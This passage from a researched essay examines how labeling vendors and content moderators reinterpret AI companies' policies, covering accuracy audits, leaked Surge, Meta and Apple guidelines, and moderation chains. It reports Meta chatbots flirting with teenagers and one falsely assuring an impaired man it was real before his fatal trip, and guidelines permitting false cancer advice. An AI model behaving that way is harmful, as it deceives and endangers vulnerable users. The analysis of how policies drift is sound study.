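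In this case the unwritten rule came from the client, so the rejection brought the labels closer to what the client wanted. Adding the missing sentence to the instructions would have cost less. A rejection also leaves labelers to work out how far the new rule extends. After this one, a cautious labeler might have started marking every pale patch of ground as gravel.

The labelers Miceli and colleagues met usually assumed that a correction from above was right. Elisabeth, a reviewer in Buenos Aires, had once been certain of an interpretation until the client rejected it. She concluded, "I had been wrong all along." When the researchers asked people at several companies to define quality, most answers amounted to doing what the client expects.

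Most corrections, though, come from the vendor's own staff. Ali reviewed the car photographs every day. When labelers drew poor outlines or treated similar damage differently, he called them into the office and worked alongside them for a few hours. Eva valued these "alignment meetings" because two people can easily interpret the same damage differently. The meetings must have made the labels more uniform, but they also spread Ali's interpretation of the client's PDF. The labelers in the invented audit described earlier came to share a mistake in much the same way.

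The Indian vendors that Wang and colleagues describe typically checked work three times. A checker responsible for four or five labelers examined every item, a senior checker examined a random sample, and a project manager did the final check before delivery. Checkers returned work that contained errors, but also correct work that they thought reflected poor practice. The labeler had to redo the item in either case, so a checker's preference can become a rule.

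### What does a quality score measure?

After the three rounds of checking, the vendors' accuracy rate was usually around 98 percent, and some companies aimed for no errors. Wang and colleagues argue that "data quality" had come to mean this number. It measured how well labels matched the vendor's or client's expectations and left out anything labelers noticed that the instructions had missed. Their evidence comes from interviews during the pandemic, mainly with people who labeled images for self-driving cars, and the researchers could not watch the checks.

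Chandhiramowuli and colleagues did watch. At the centers they visited, whenever a checker changed a labeler's verdict, the original verdict went into the records as that labeler's error. The accuracy rate therefore measured agreement with the checker, even on cases where both answers were defensible. (Scale AI's gold labels for OpenAI had a similar limitation, since they recorded what Scale's own trusted labelers had agreed on.)

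This kind of scoring can also change which cases get a label. In one project, labelers decided whether two products in online shops were the same. A labeler named Teju could not tell whether one product was a film or a video game, and neither could the colleagues who came to help. One of them advised Teju to skip the task, because a drop in accuracy would lead to a meeting and a lecture.

An example shows why this was good advice. Suppose a labeler has 200 cases, 180 clear and 20 ambiguous. If the labeler gets all the clear ones right and the checker overrules half of the ambiguous ones, that makes ten errors, or 95 percent accuracy. Skipping the ambiguous cases would raise the labeler's accuracy to 100 percent, but the client would lose the cases most likely to reveal a gap in its guideline. In a chatbot project, those might be requests where honesty and kindness conflict.

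Other scores can discourage labelers from questioning a ruling. The centers rated each labeler from 1 to 4 on a combination of productivity, accuracy and "goodwill", which included compliance. Many of the vendors in Wang and colleagues' study raised daily targets as soon as most labelers could meet them, and reworked items did not count toward the target. Labelers were therefore safer learning the checker's preferences than arguing about what the client meant.

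The checks are still useful for catching missing labels and misplaced outlines, including those caused by faulty software. Labelers also used more judgment than the scores recorded. At one center, three or four people worked together on the bill of an adult who had taken three children through a cashierless shop. Each labeler followed one child on video to see which products the child kept and which the adult put back. The center's records had room for only one labeler per verdict, so the data would not show how the group had reached its decision.

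A client that relies on a vendor's figures also has to consider what the vendor uses them for. In the shopping project, the center ran quality checks at its own expense, though the client had not asked for them. It reported a score of 99.5 percent and used the result in a proposal for the client to pay for dedicated checkers. The figure may well have been right, but the center had a commercial interest in it and measured the work against its own reading of the task. One practitioner interviewed by Wang and colleagues instead hid test items among the ordinary work. If the client writes the answers to such items, the score measures how well labelers match the client's reading.

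### What is known about chatbot projects?

Nobody has published an equally close study of a vendor that rates chatbot answers for a leading AI company, so recent evidence comes from leaks, surveys and interviews. Digital systems still measure and observe people while they label data or moderate content, according to *Engineered precarities* (2026), a report by the German development agency GIZ based on more than 35 expert interviews.

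Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, quotes rules for contractors who review other contractors' work on OpenAI projects, partly to catch people who use AI to do it. One document forbids reviewers to use AI-detection software, which it describes as unreliable, and tells them to judge "the overall pattern, not one clue". It also says "Do not tell evaluators why you suspect AI", on the grounds that people who know the signs can hide them more easily.

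The document shows what reviewers were supposed to do, while Cox's account of what they actually do relies on contractors who spoke anonymously. One said that people often post examples in Slack and ask, "Is this AI?", and that the answer is usually yes. Two said that contractors had lost their jobs for using AI. According to the article, the signs reviewers look for can include repeated words, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast work. People in such a Slack channel could easily develop their own idea of what human writing looks like, and the people under review would know only that their work had failed.

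The secrecy makes sense because a published list of signs would help cheats. But it could also lead honest contractors who write polished prose quickly to slow down or avoid dashes, which would change the written critiques in the training data for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT's answers. Cox reports no evidence that this has happened. The rule also concerns whether a person did the work, not which answer is better, so it shows that a project can deliberately hide a review standard from labelers, but not that anyone distorted OpenAI's policy.

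A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox about choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. A better briefing wouldn't have changed those choices, so they aren't value drift, but an auditor who looked only at the labels could mistake them for a misunderstanding.

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, published in September 2025 by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity, covers more people but contains less detail about any one project. It draws on 15 interviews and a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, employed by 28 vendors. Of those surveyed, 87 percent said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. Among workers whose tasks had estimated times, more than half said the estimate was often too short for accurate work. The report also lists unclear evaluation metrics as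 one way workers lack control over their work.

These figures reflect workers' opinions of their training, and they probably overstate the problem across the industry because the organizers recruited through social media and worker networks, which are likely to attract people with complaints. The respondents also did many kinds of work, from rating search results to evaluating chatbots. Even so, workers without adequate training have to learn the standard some other way, most likely from a colleague's advice or a reviewer's rejection. A survey can't show whether the standard they learned that way matched the client's.

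### Do biases come from managers or from labelers?

Miceli and colleagues trace bias mainly to clients and managers. Scheuerman, Woodruff and Brubaker (2025), in *How Data Workers Shape Datasets*, emphasize the labelers more. They interviewed and observed freelancers and employees of outsourcing companies who collected and labeled image data about human identity, such as demographic categories and clothing. They found that workers' "positionality", the social position and experience from which they see other people, influenced their decisions.

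The two accounts are closer than they first appear. Scheuerman and colleagues found that unintended social biases arise when a client's instructions fail to address workers' perspectives, and they stress that other people in the chain have perspectives too. Miceli and colleagues describe labelers mostly following instructions, but labelers still made many decisions in the facial recognition project they describe. The client imposed seven ethnic categories, and the labelers decided which faces belonged in each. One labeler also chose five keywords freely for every photograph and found most of them "pretty obvious", though what seems obvious surely depends in part on who is looking.

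The choice of workplaces may explain some of the difference. Miceli and colleagues picked companies with traditional hierarchies because they expected to trace decisions to particular people there. At such companies, they were almost certain to see the influence of managers. The other study included freelancers, who may have fewer people above them to correct their first impression.

Observation and interviews can show that both influences exist, but not which one changes more labels. The argument-labeling experiment by Jakobsen and colleagues comes close to the right design because it varied the guideline and the labelers' politics separately, but it did not include a vendor's training. A company could add that by recruiting labelers in two countries to label the same photographs. A random half of each group would get only the client's written instructions, and the other half would also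 go through the vendor's briefing, chat rulings and reviews.

In an invented example, groups judge whether the person in each photograph is wearing formal clothes. The table gives the share of photographs each group labels as formal.

| What labelers receive | Country A | Country B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions only | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Written instructions and vendor's training | 72% | 68% | 4 points |

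The labelers' country makes a large difference when they have only the written instructions. The vendor's training removes most of that difference, but it also raises the average share of photographs labeled "formal" from 50 to 70 percent. Someone could conclude that labelers shape the data by studying only the first row, or that managers do by studying only the second. If the client would have labeled 52 percent of the photographs "formal", the training made the labelers more consistent but moved them further from the client. If the 20-point difference between countries had remained after training, the labelers' own perspectives would have survived the vendor's control. The company should also compare the answers photograph by photograph.

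Vendors that log every changed verdict already have some evidence of how review changes labels. If labelers from different backgrounds give different first answers and the difference disappears after review, the reviewers removed it. Having reviewers from different backgrounds check the same first answers would help show whether they replaced it with the client's view or their own. Such logs would still understate the vendor's influence, because labelers gave their first answers after going through its briefings and learning how it would score them.

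## Do the rules that labelers follow match the company's own policy?

Vendors normally keep their instructions and their logs of changed verdicts private. Outsiders mostly see such documents when someone leaves a file publicly accessible or passes one to a reporter. Three became public within about a month in the summer of 2025. Surge AI, a labeling vendor, had produced two of them, a list of websites for work on Anthropic's models and a set of safety guidelines. Meta wrote the third, a set of standards for its chatbots, and then disowned part of it.

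### The website list Anthropic said it had never seen

In July 2025, Business Insider reported on a spreadsheet of websites that Surge's contractors could and could not use while helping to fine-tune Anthropic's models. Price (2025) reproduces parts of the article in *Here's the List of Websites Gig Workers Used to Fine-Tune Anthropic's AI*. The allowed list had more than 120 sites, including ten American universities, Bloomberg and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* in Tom's Guide, the banned list had more than 50 sites, including *The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal*, Reddit and Stanford University.

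An Anthropic spokesperson said the list "was created by a third-party vendor without our involvement," according to beSpacific's *Here's the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic's AI*. Anthropic said it had not known of the list until that day. Surge declined to comment on who had made the list, and closed public access to its project files after Business Insider contacted the company.

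This is the most direct public case of a vendor adding a rule that its client hadn't seen. But the evidence is Anthropic's own statement, which covers the spreadsheet and not every conversation that led to it. Someone at Anthropic might have asked Surge to keep labelers away from certain publishers and left Surge to fill in the names.

Nobody has explained the choice of sites. Tom's Guide says the most likely reason for the bans is licensing or copyright, and notes that Reddit had sued Anthropic. But the Mayo Clinic, Cornell and Morningstar were on the allowed list, and told Business Insider that they had no agreement with Anthropic for this use of their material. Quality is an even worse explanation, because Harvard was allowed and Stanford was banned, and it is hard to think of a standard of reliability that would separate them.

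Another possibility is that Surge was trying to follow one of Anthropic's rules. Anthropic tells website owners that blocking its crawler, the program that collects web pages for training, signals that their future material should stay out of its training data. The rule is about automated collection, but a careful project manager at Surge could have extended it to labelers who take material from websites by hand, which would be a repair. Archived copies of the sites' crawler settings would help test this guess.

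The list could have influenced the data without producing any bad answers. Suppose a labeler writes an example answer about working conditions at a large retailer. The labeler is allowed to use Bloomberg, but not the two newspapers or employees' Reddit posts. The answer can still be accurate and well sourced, and a reviewer at Anthropic would have no reason to reject it. The effect would appear only across thousands of answers, as a set of sources that nobody cites. Anthropic could have looked for it by counting the websites cited in the finished data.

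Anthropic might have approved every entry if it had seen the list, in which case the list wouldn't count as value drift. The company's statement doesn't address what it would have decided.

### A safety guide with no known client

Inc.'s *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (2025) describes an 83-page document titled "Updated Safety Guidance", which Surge had also left open to anyone with the link. The guidance covered medical advice, sexual content, violence, hate speech and other subjects, and included rulings on individual requests.

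In one of its blunter rulings, the guide banned medical advice altogether and told labelers to "serve a punt disclaimer" that sends the user to a healthcare professional. In the earlier heartburn example, the answer that only advises seeing a doctor would clearly pass. The answer with general information and warning signs would pass only if the labeler didn't count it as advice.

Other rulings made finer distinctions. A chatbot should refuse the question "how do I break into an office building?" but could answer "how do people break into office buildings?" in general terms. It should refuse to write an essay about gay people pushing an agenda, but could answer a request for a good joke about gay people, as long as the joke wasn't insulting. The guide's reason for allowing the joke was that the user might be looking for inoffensive humor. A labeler can apply that reason to jokes about other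 groups, which wouldn't be possible with the verdict alone.

The introduction may have affected more labels than any of these rulings. It said that most of the changes let chatbots do more than before, and warned labelers who marked things as unsafe "when you personally think it would be fine" that they might be misreading the rules. This gave labelers a reason to recheck the rules when they found a forbidden response harmless, but not when they found a permitted one harmful. That was a sensible correction if labelers had been too strict. The vendor's instruction in the invented audit, "when in doubt, refuse," pushes the other way. Either sentence could change many labels without altering any rule about content.

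Under one instruction, labelers were to treat "claims of AI taking over the world" as "not a dangerous content violation" and mark them "Unrelated to Safety". Inc. took this to mean that superintelligent AI isn't a cause for concern. Thomas le Bonniec, who studies digital labor at the Polytechnic Institute of Paris, told the magazine that leaving the topic out showed a "techno-solutionist" way of thinking.

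The quoted words support a narrower reading because they classify content. Labelers can mark a prediction of an AI takeover as harmless to discuss whether or not it is true. A user who makes that prediction isn't asking for help to hurt anyone, and a chatbot that refused to discuss it would be useless to a student writing an essay on the idea.

Even on that reading, the instruction is too broad. A labeler could apply "claims of AI taking over the world" to a frightened user asking whether AI will take over, a novelist requesting a scene in which it does, and a chatbot announcing, unprompted, that it plans to. A company checking its models for signs of hostile intentions would want to find the chatbot's announcement, but the label would not distinguish it from the user's question or the novelist's scene. The guide may have covered a chatbot's own statements elsewhere, but Inc. quotes no such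 passage.

Surge took the guide offline after Inc. contacted it. A spokesperson said the document was "several years old" and "purely for our internal research", and that its examples were deliberately provocative so that models could learn what danger looks like. But the guide was last updated on 16 July 2024, only a year before the article. Both could be true if Surge wrote the text years ago and kept editing it, and the 2024 edit may have been trivial. The "internal research" claim is harder to reconcile with the guide's introduction, which was addressed to working labelers and described how the rules had changed, unless those labelers were producing data for Surge's own experiments.

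It is unclear whose policy the safety guide was meant to express. Surge's customers include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, according to the wiki article *Surge AI*. In its summary of Inc.'s report, Futurism mentioned Anthropic's Claude as an example of the models that Surge's contractors train. Neither report establishes that the labelers who had the website list also used the safety guide.

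The guide can't be evidence of value drift because its client is unknown, so there is no policy author whose judgment could be compared with it. If Surge wrote the guide for its own research, Surge was the policy author. If Surge reused it on paid projects, several companies' models may have learned the same rulings on medical advice and burglary, whatever each company's policy said. Surge's customers could ask Surge whether it reused the guide.

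### Which part of Meta's document was the policy?

Meta's staff and contractors used a document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", to decide which responses were acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. Jeff Horwitz of Reuters revealed it on 14 August 2025 in two articles, which appear in full in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, had approved it.

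Among other things, the standards allowed chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children, help users argue for racist claims, and give false medical information. Meta confirmed the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages on romantic conversations with children, which its spokesman Andy Stone called "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". He also acknowledged that Meta had enforced those policies inconsistently.

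Stone explained more fully in The Verge's *Meta's AI policies let chatbots get romantic with minors* that teams working through hypothetical scenarios had produced hundreds of examples, notes and annotations "separate from the policies", and that some of these contained the errors. If that is right, this is a very clear case of value drift, because the policy prohibited something, a person writing examples allowed it, and contractors consulted the document that contained the examples.

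Other explanations fit the same facts. Meta's policy leaders may have known about the permission and accepted it, in which case the removal was a change of policy prompted by a reporter's questions. They may have approved the 200 pages without reading every example, or someone may have added the examples after they approved the rest. The labelers' document departed from the leaders' wishes only if the leaders missed the examples or never saw them.

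Some evidence suggests that Meta accepted the passages. They included a note stating the general principle behind the permitted response, so they were more than a stray example. Current and former employees told Reuters that the rules reflected Meta's emphasis on getting people to use its chatbots more. Two people said that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had complained to product managers that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta also kept its permission for romantic role-play with adults, so allowing romance in general was deliberate. None of this proves that anyone senior agreed to extend that permission to children. Meta's chatbots were open to users from the age of 13, and a writer working through hypothetical cases could have applied a general permission to these younger users without asking.

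The document's version history would show when the passages were added and who approved the text containing them. Senator Josh Hawley's (2025) *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* demanded every version of the standards and said a Senate subcommittee intended to learn who had approved them and how long they had applied. When The Verge reported on the document, Stone had not explained who added the notes.

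In an example about false medical information, the standards allowed a chatbot to name a worthless treatment for advanced cancer because there was "no policy requirement for information to be accurate". The guideline writer had noticed that the policy didn't mention accuracy and treated the omission as permission. Elsewhere, the standards prohibited definitive healthcare advice in language such as "I recommend". A labeler who followed only those two passages might reject "I recommend that you see a specialist" and accept a response naming the worthless treatment.

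Meta kept the provisions on false information but called another startling permission in the same document an error. Neither a contractor nor an outsider reading the standards in July 2025 could have guessed which of the two the company would call an error.

### Later disclosures about Meta and Apple

Business Insider obtained Meta's revised guidelines the following month. Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots* reports that contractors were now using these guidelines to train the chatbots, and that the guidelines listed acceptable and unacceptable content to try to prevent age-inappropriate conversations with children. So the correction reached at least the contractors' written instructions.

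In September 2025, Politico reported on guidelines for labelers working on Apple's models in Barcelona, where the vendor TransPerfect employed about 200 people on the project. Its reporters could compare documents from two periods, one used from 2024 to early 2025 and one issued in March 2025. (The reporting on OpenAI's Project Lily offers no such comparison.) According to 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes*, the later document no longer had sections on "intolerance" and "systemic racism", and its list of sensitive topics now included vaccines, elections and policies on diversity, equity and inclusion.

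Apple replied that claims of a shift in its approach or policy were "completely false". TransPerfect said it had received more than 70 updates to its guidelines in a year, and that none had changed any policy. Neither company denied the specific edits. AppleInsider's *Apple's AI training guideline update twisted into political conspiracy* defends Apple by arguing that a change in guidelines isn't a change in policy. According to the article, marking a topic as controversial only means that labelers should examine the model's answer more closely and expect more context and evidence.

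That defense is weaker than it sounds, because the policy Apple pointed to is a set of four public principles for responsible AI that are broad enough to fit both versions of the guidelines. If labelers started to expect more context in answers about vaccines, the model could learn to add qualifications it had previously left out, without any change to the principles. But Politico's comparison doesn't show drift, because Apple itself issued the March version and the edits may be what its policy authors wanted.

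According to AppleInsider, the labelers were not supposed to know they were working for Apple, although some clues suggested it. Without those clues, even a conscientious labeler couldn't have compared the guidelines with the company's published principles.

### From a leaked rule to a trained model

A rule in a document changes a chatbot only if labelers use the document, the rule changes their labels, and those labels affect a model.

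| Step | Surge's website list | Surge's safety guide | Meta's standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The document is genuine | Surge restricted access and said it was investigating | Surge acknowledged it | Meta confirmed it |
| Labelers used it for a known company's models | Yes, for Anthropic, according to Business Insider | Unknown; Surge says internal research | Yes, according to Reuters |
| It departed from the policy author's wishes | Unknown | No known policy to compare | Meta says so for the passages on children |
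| It changed the labels | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| It changed a released model | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |

Only Meta's document supports the claim that labelers' written rules contradicted the company's stated policy, and it does so because Meta said the two conflicted. The website list shows a rule that the client says it didn't know about, but not that the rule contradicted the client's policy.

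Meta's chatbots behaved as the standards allowed. Reuters notes that *The Wall Street Journal* had already reported them flirting with teenagers. But the standards may not have caused this, because they set only a minimum. Horwitz explains in *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots* (Hendrix, 2025) that an acceptable response wasn't necessarily a good one, only one that gave the company no reason to adjust the model. If labelers mark a flirtatious reply and a neutral one as equally acceptable, the model keeps whatever tendency it already had. That tendency may have come from romantic fiction in its training text or from the persona Meta gave it.

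The same problem arises with a death that Reuters reported. In March 2025 Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man in New Jersey whose mind had declined after a stroke, set out to meet a Meta chatbot that had assured him it was real. He fell on the way and died of his injuries. Reuters found no restriction in the standards on chatbots claiming to be real people. A rule against such claims might have led labelers to rate them lower, but its absence doesn't explain why the chatbot made them.

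Human ratings are only one influence on a model. Anthropic's *Model Training Notice* also lists carefully prepared examples and training on written principles, and either could reinforce a vendor's rule or cancel it out.

Leaks also don't show how common such rules are. Reporters quote the most alarming passages from a 200-page document, so readers can't tell whether five rulings in it were bad or fifty. Leaks also overrepresent vendors that leave their files open. A vendor with worse guidelines but better security would never appear in the news. Inc. notes that earlier in 2025, Scale AI had made much the same mistake as Surge.

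Willison (2025), in *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids*, calls documents like Meta's some of the best available documentation of how to expect these systems to behave. They are more specific than most public principles. But to learn whether a rule changed a model, a company would have to train two copies on labels written under guidelines that differed only in that rule. Anthropic could have half of a group of labelers write example answers with Surge's website list and half without it, train a model on each set, and compare the sources the models cite. An outsider can only compare a chatbot's behavior before and after a correction such as Meta's, and any difference might come from a change to the company's filters in the same week.

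## What does outsourced content moderation show about the same chain?

Social media companies were passing policies through vendors years before anyone hired labelers for a chatbot. Content moderators decide whether posts flagged by users or software break the platform's rules. The platform publishes those rules, but many moderators work for a vendor and follow longer, confidential standards. Some vendors do both moderation and data labeling. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa in an Era of Digital Apartheid* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2026) describes how the outsourcing company Sama had people in Kenya moderate Facebook posts and also classify disturbing content to train ChatGPT's systems.

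Outsiders can see more of this chain in content moderation than in chatbot labeling. The policies at the top are public, users notice when a post disappears, and moderators have sued platforms and talked to reporters despite signing non-disclosure agreements. But as with the labeling companies, most of the evidence comes from interviews and reveals little about how often a rule changes as it passes down the chain.

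### How many sets of rules does a moderator follow?

The best-documented case is Facebook's moderation site in Phoenix, Arizona, where the vendor Cognizant had about 1,000 moderators. For *The Trauma Floor*, Newton (2019) interviewed a dozen current and former employees, then visited the site at Facebook's invitation. A Facebook spokeswoman said the employees' stories did not reflect the daily experience of most contractors. The table compares the rules Newton describes with their closest counterparts in AI labeling.

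| What guided moderators in Phoenix | Where it came from | Nearest counterpart in AI labeling |
|---|---|---|
| Public community standards | Facebook | A published policy such as the Model Spec |
| Longer internal guidelines, including "Known Questions", a 15,000-word commentary on hard cases | Facebook | The guideline |
| Near-daily posts on Workplace, Facebook's internal network, and occasional slide decks | Facebook and managers | Chat messages and training decks |
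| A consensus reached during breaking news | Moderators | Labelers' chat groups |
| Rulings on cases the standards didn't cover | Cognizant's team leaders | A vendor lead's answers |
| Verdicts on a sample of decisions | Cognizant's auditors, with checks by Facebook | A checker's corrections |

Official policy changes usually arrived every other Wednesday, but guidance on current events came almost daily through Workplace, which ranked posts by attention rather than date. During tragedies such as the 2017 Las Vegas shooting, managers would tell moderators to remove a video and then, a few hours later, to leave it up. Six people told Newton they had made mistakes because an outdated post was at the top of their feed. Moderators were willing to apply the current rule, and someone had written it down, but they followed the old one because Workplace showed it to them first.

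Users see only the first row of the table. In a case about breast cancer symptoms and nudity, the Oversight Board, which Facebook set up to review some of its moderation decisions, recommended that the company always tell users which rule it had applied. The Board later found that the company's published information showed only partial implementation. Even if Facebook fully implemented the recommendation, users would be told a public rule, while the moderator may have relied on an entry in Known Questions or a Workplace post from that morning. In January 2019, for example, Facebook told moderators to consider recent heartbreak when judging hatred toward a gender. "I hate all men" still broke the rules, but the same words after news of a breakup did not, which a user who knew only the general ban could not have predicted.

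### How does the auditor's reading become the policy?

Facebook told its vendors to put "accuracy" above every other measure. Newton follows the process through a moderator called Miguel:

1. Miguel makes up to 400 decisions a day, or roughly 1,500 a week, and spends less than 30 seconds on each. He decides whether a post breaks the rules and, if so, which rule. Removing the right post for the wrong reason counts as an error.
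2. Facebook randomly selects 50 or 60 of the week's decisions, and an auditor at Cognizant, who earns a dollar an hour more than Miguel, reviews them.
3. Facebook's own employees check some of the auditor's verdicts, and the results produce an accuracy score.
4. If the score falls below 95 percent, Miguel's job is at risk.

The Phoenix site had never kept its score at the 95 percent target for long. The score usually ranged from the high 80s to the low 90s, and it was about 92 when Newton's article appeared.

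A sample of 60 allows three errors. A moderator who would agree with the auditor on 97 percent of all decisions would have four or more errors in about one week in ten by chance alone. Moderators therefore had good reason to appeal every error. They called this "getting the point back". The appeal went to the auditor who had marked the decision wrong. Cognizant then made appeals harder by requiring approval from a "subject matter expert", a contractor who knew the policies better, before the auditor would see them. Moderators who had lost too many points sometimes appealed to Facebook itself, but Newton heard that Facebook didn't always get through the backlog before Cognizant fired them.

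Under these conditions, a moderator who thinks the auditor has misread a rule can dispute each point or start deciding as the auditor would. The second choice is safer, and it raises the moderator's score whether or not the auditor is right. "Accuracy is only judged by agreement," Miguel said, adding that if he and the auditor both allowed an obvious sale of heroin, the record would show a correct decision.

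Cognizant's managers also discouraged questions to Facebook, apparently for fear of annoying the client. Three former moderators described one result. The community standards did not explicitly prohibit erotic asphyxiation, so a team leader ruled that images of choking could stay up unless the fingers pressed into the skin of the person being choked. The rule is easy to check and apply consistently, so it suits an accuracy score well. It is unknown whether Facebook's policy team would have agreed with it.

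Facebook's check of the auditors is the main safeguard against such a rule, but one could still go unnoticed. Suppose the team leader has 20 moderators, one post in 200 shows choking, and Facebook rechecks a tenth of the auditors' verdicts. The team makes 30,000 decisions a week, 150 of them about choking. About six of those reach an auditor, who has learned the same rule and approves them. Facebook rechecks one roughly every two weeks. If its employee disagrees, the error looks like one moderator's mistake unless someone groups the disagreements by subject.

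Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019) says an outside advisory group took a more favorable view of the audits, finding the company's way of checking accuracy well designed, if Facebook carried it out as described. The Phoenix score offers some support for this, because the site would not have fallen three points short of its target if auditors had approved everything. But the shortfall could mean that moderators had misread the policy, that auditors had, or that the policy was unclear.

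Moderators could also pressure auditors. One auditor, Randy, said that moderators had waited by his car and threatened him five or six times in a year to make him reverse a verdict. An auditor who gave in would have raised the site's accuracy score without improving any decision.

Outsource Accelerator, a trade publication, reported that Cognizant's site in Tampa also had a contractual target, of 98 percent, and consistently missed it. In 2026, GIZ still listed accuracy and volume targets, and low tolerance for mistakes, among the conditions of this work. IHRB's *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation*, by a researcher at the labor rights group Equidem, reports that low, task-based pay penalizes workers who miss their targets. It draws on interviews with 113 moderators and labelers in Colombia, Kenya and the Philippines.

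### Do moderators have any discretion?

Two studies of moderation in India seem to conflict. For a dissertation at the Free University of Berlin, Sana Ahmad (2023) drew on 66 interviews, three participant observations and 99 survey responses. Ahmad found that technology firms control the outsourced work directly and that the work is so standardized that moderators have little room for judgment.

A chapter from the same fieldwork, *Who moderates my social media?* (2023), explains how the control works. It uses 35 interviews from early 2019, including nine with moderators and six with managers at Indian vendors. No international platform took part. Platforms typically write the policies and manage the training, while vendors handle hiring, wages and discipline. Depending on the contract, a moderator can delete a post and ban its author, or can only tag the post with a policy, after which a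 quality analyst or team leader may make the final decision. Vendors warn moderators who keep missing their targets, then give them simpler work, and finally fire them.

A platform that trains the moderators itself removes one of the hand-offs that went wrong in OpenAI's 2019 project. But the contracts Ahmad describes use measures such as the number of posts and the time taken, which are poor evidence of how a moderator understands a rule. Moderators who can reach the client may still be unable to ask it questions about meaning. A live-streaming moderator quoted in Ahmad's *Within and Without* (2019) could send videos to the client's California office, which would alert local intelligence within 24 hours. That route is for emergencies, and probably not for questions about a puzzling joke.

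Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas (2025), in *To let content be or not be*, looked more closely at moderation decisions by interviewing 16 moderators in India and watching some of them work over screen sharing. According to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025), these moderators routinely received about 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, or one every 19 seconds. Their platforms expected at least 95 percent accuracy.

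The number of clicks each action required influenced what moderators did with a post. *Hard labour conditions of online moderators directly affect how well the internet is policed* (2025), the researchers' summary of their study, describes a moderator whose software needed four steps to make a post less visible but only two to remove it. She skipped the posts flagged for reduced visibility, so impersonations often stayed up until another moderator dealt with them. On some platforms, the university reports, moderators instead removed such posts because removal was quicker. The same design fault can therefore make enforcement either too weak or too harsh. This isn't value drift in the sense used here, because these moderators could have known exactly what the policy team wanted and still lacked the time to do it.

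Another moderator's supervisor did change a rule. The moderator's software highlighted suspicious words in yellow so that a person could judge them in context. The supervisor told her to leave no highlighted words on a profile, which in effect banned them, and the researchers watched her delete them without considering the context.

Over time, moderators also reduced the long guidelines, for their own use, to a few memorable "dos and don'ts" that covered the clearest violations. If most posts are easy, moderators who use such a list will pass most audits, and its gaps will show up only in the difficult cases.

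The two accounts fit together if strict targets cause some of the improvising. A platform that controls a moderator's software, pace and options in detail can leave no time to consult the guideline. The moderator then works from a shorter private list that the platform didn't write. Lipsky similarly argued that more rules can give street-level workers more discretion. However, sixteen interviews can't show how common the private lists are, and the abstract of Ahmad's dissertation describes control over the work but not whether moderators' decisions matched the platforms' policies.

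### What happens when a policy crosses languages?

In *Content Moderation in the Global South*, Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur (2025) compared moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a nonprofit in Washington. Over 18 months, they interviewed moderators, users, advocates and company representatives, and surveyed 562 frequent social media users.

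Quechua has the longest chain of restatements. Former moderators had to apply a policy translated from English into Spanish and then into Quechua. Some of the words and concepts it used to define offensive speech meant nothing in Quechua. Harmful Quechua posts stayed up because their terms had no Spanish equivalent, so moderators could find no clear violation. One company representative said that some posts were machine-translated into Spanish for review. Meaning could therefore be lost from the policy, the post or both before a moderator compared them.

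Some gaps were in the original policy. Users in the Tamil study said platforms ignored caste-based harassment because the platforms' American policies did not list caste as a protected characteristic. Even a perfect translation would have left caste out. Moderators in these languages had little power to change a policy, even when they were the company's resident experts.

TikTok instead varied some of its rules by region. Its moderators would remove a video of a woman in short sleeves if it came from a Gulf country but allow the same video from Tunisia. Kenyan users could post about khat, a plant people chew as a stimulant, but Tanzanian users could not. A moderator at one vendor had instructions to measure visible cleavage in centimeters. Regional rules may suit local norms better than a single global policy, though they can also silence people who want to challenge those norms. Regional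 rules are also harder to pass on. Moderators often forgot which interpretation applied to which region, and many seemed confused about it during the interviews. Moderators working under one global policy said their work was easier because they had only one set of interpretations to learn.

Training did little to close these gaps. It usually lasted two weeks, relied on Western examples such as the pages of American celebrities, and ended with a dialect test and a policy test that moderators described as easy. Afterwards they had to review 700 to 1,000 cases a day.

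In the survey, about 58 percent of Tamil respondents said a platform had removed or restricted their content, compared with 22 percent of Kiswahili respondents. Some of the removals may have been correct, and the survey had no way to check them, so these figures are not error rates. One Tamil user had read a platform's terms several times and still lost posts that seemed to comply. A moderator may have made a mistake, or the posts may have broken an internal rule that the user had no way to read.

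### Did culture or unclear rules cause the errors?

When a vendor's decisions differ from what a platform expected, people at the platform may blame the moderators' background. Roberts (2014) recorded a well-known example in *Behind the Screen*, a dissertation based on in-depth interviews with moderators in several sectors and analysis of the industry's websites and job advertisements. Max Breen, a moderator at a large American company that the dissertation calls MegaTech, said that an earlier attempt to outsource the work to India had been "such a disaster" that the company canceled it. The Indian contractors had removed family beach pictures because people in them wore bikinis. Max thought a policy based on American or Western European culture could not work there.

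This is weak evidence. Max joined the company after the outsourcing, so the account is second-hand, and it omits the wording of the rule and the number of pictures. MegaTech also resumed outsourcing abroad. Josh Santos, another moderator, said that about four months into his contract the company sent out the "low hanging fruit", meaning spam and pornography that a moderator could recognize in half a second. The in-house team kept videos that needed more thought, such as a 15-minute monologue that might turn out to be hate speech. MegaTech apparently decided that overseas moderators could apply its rules on sex in obvious cases.

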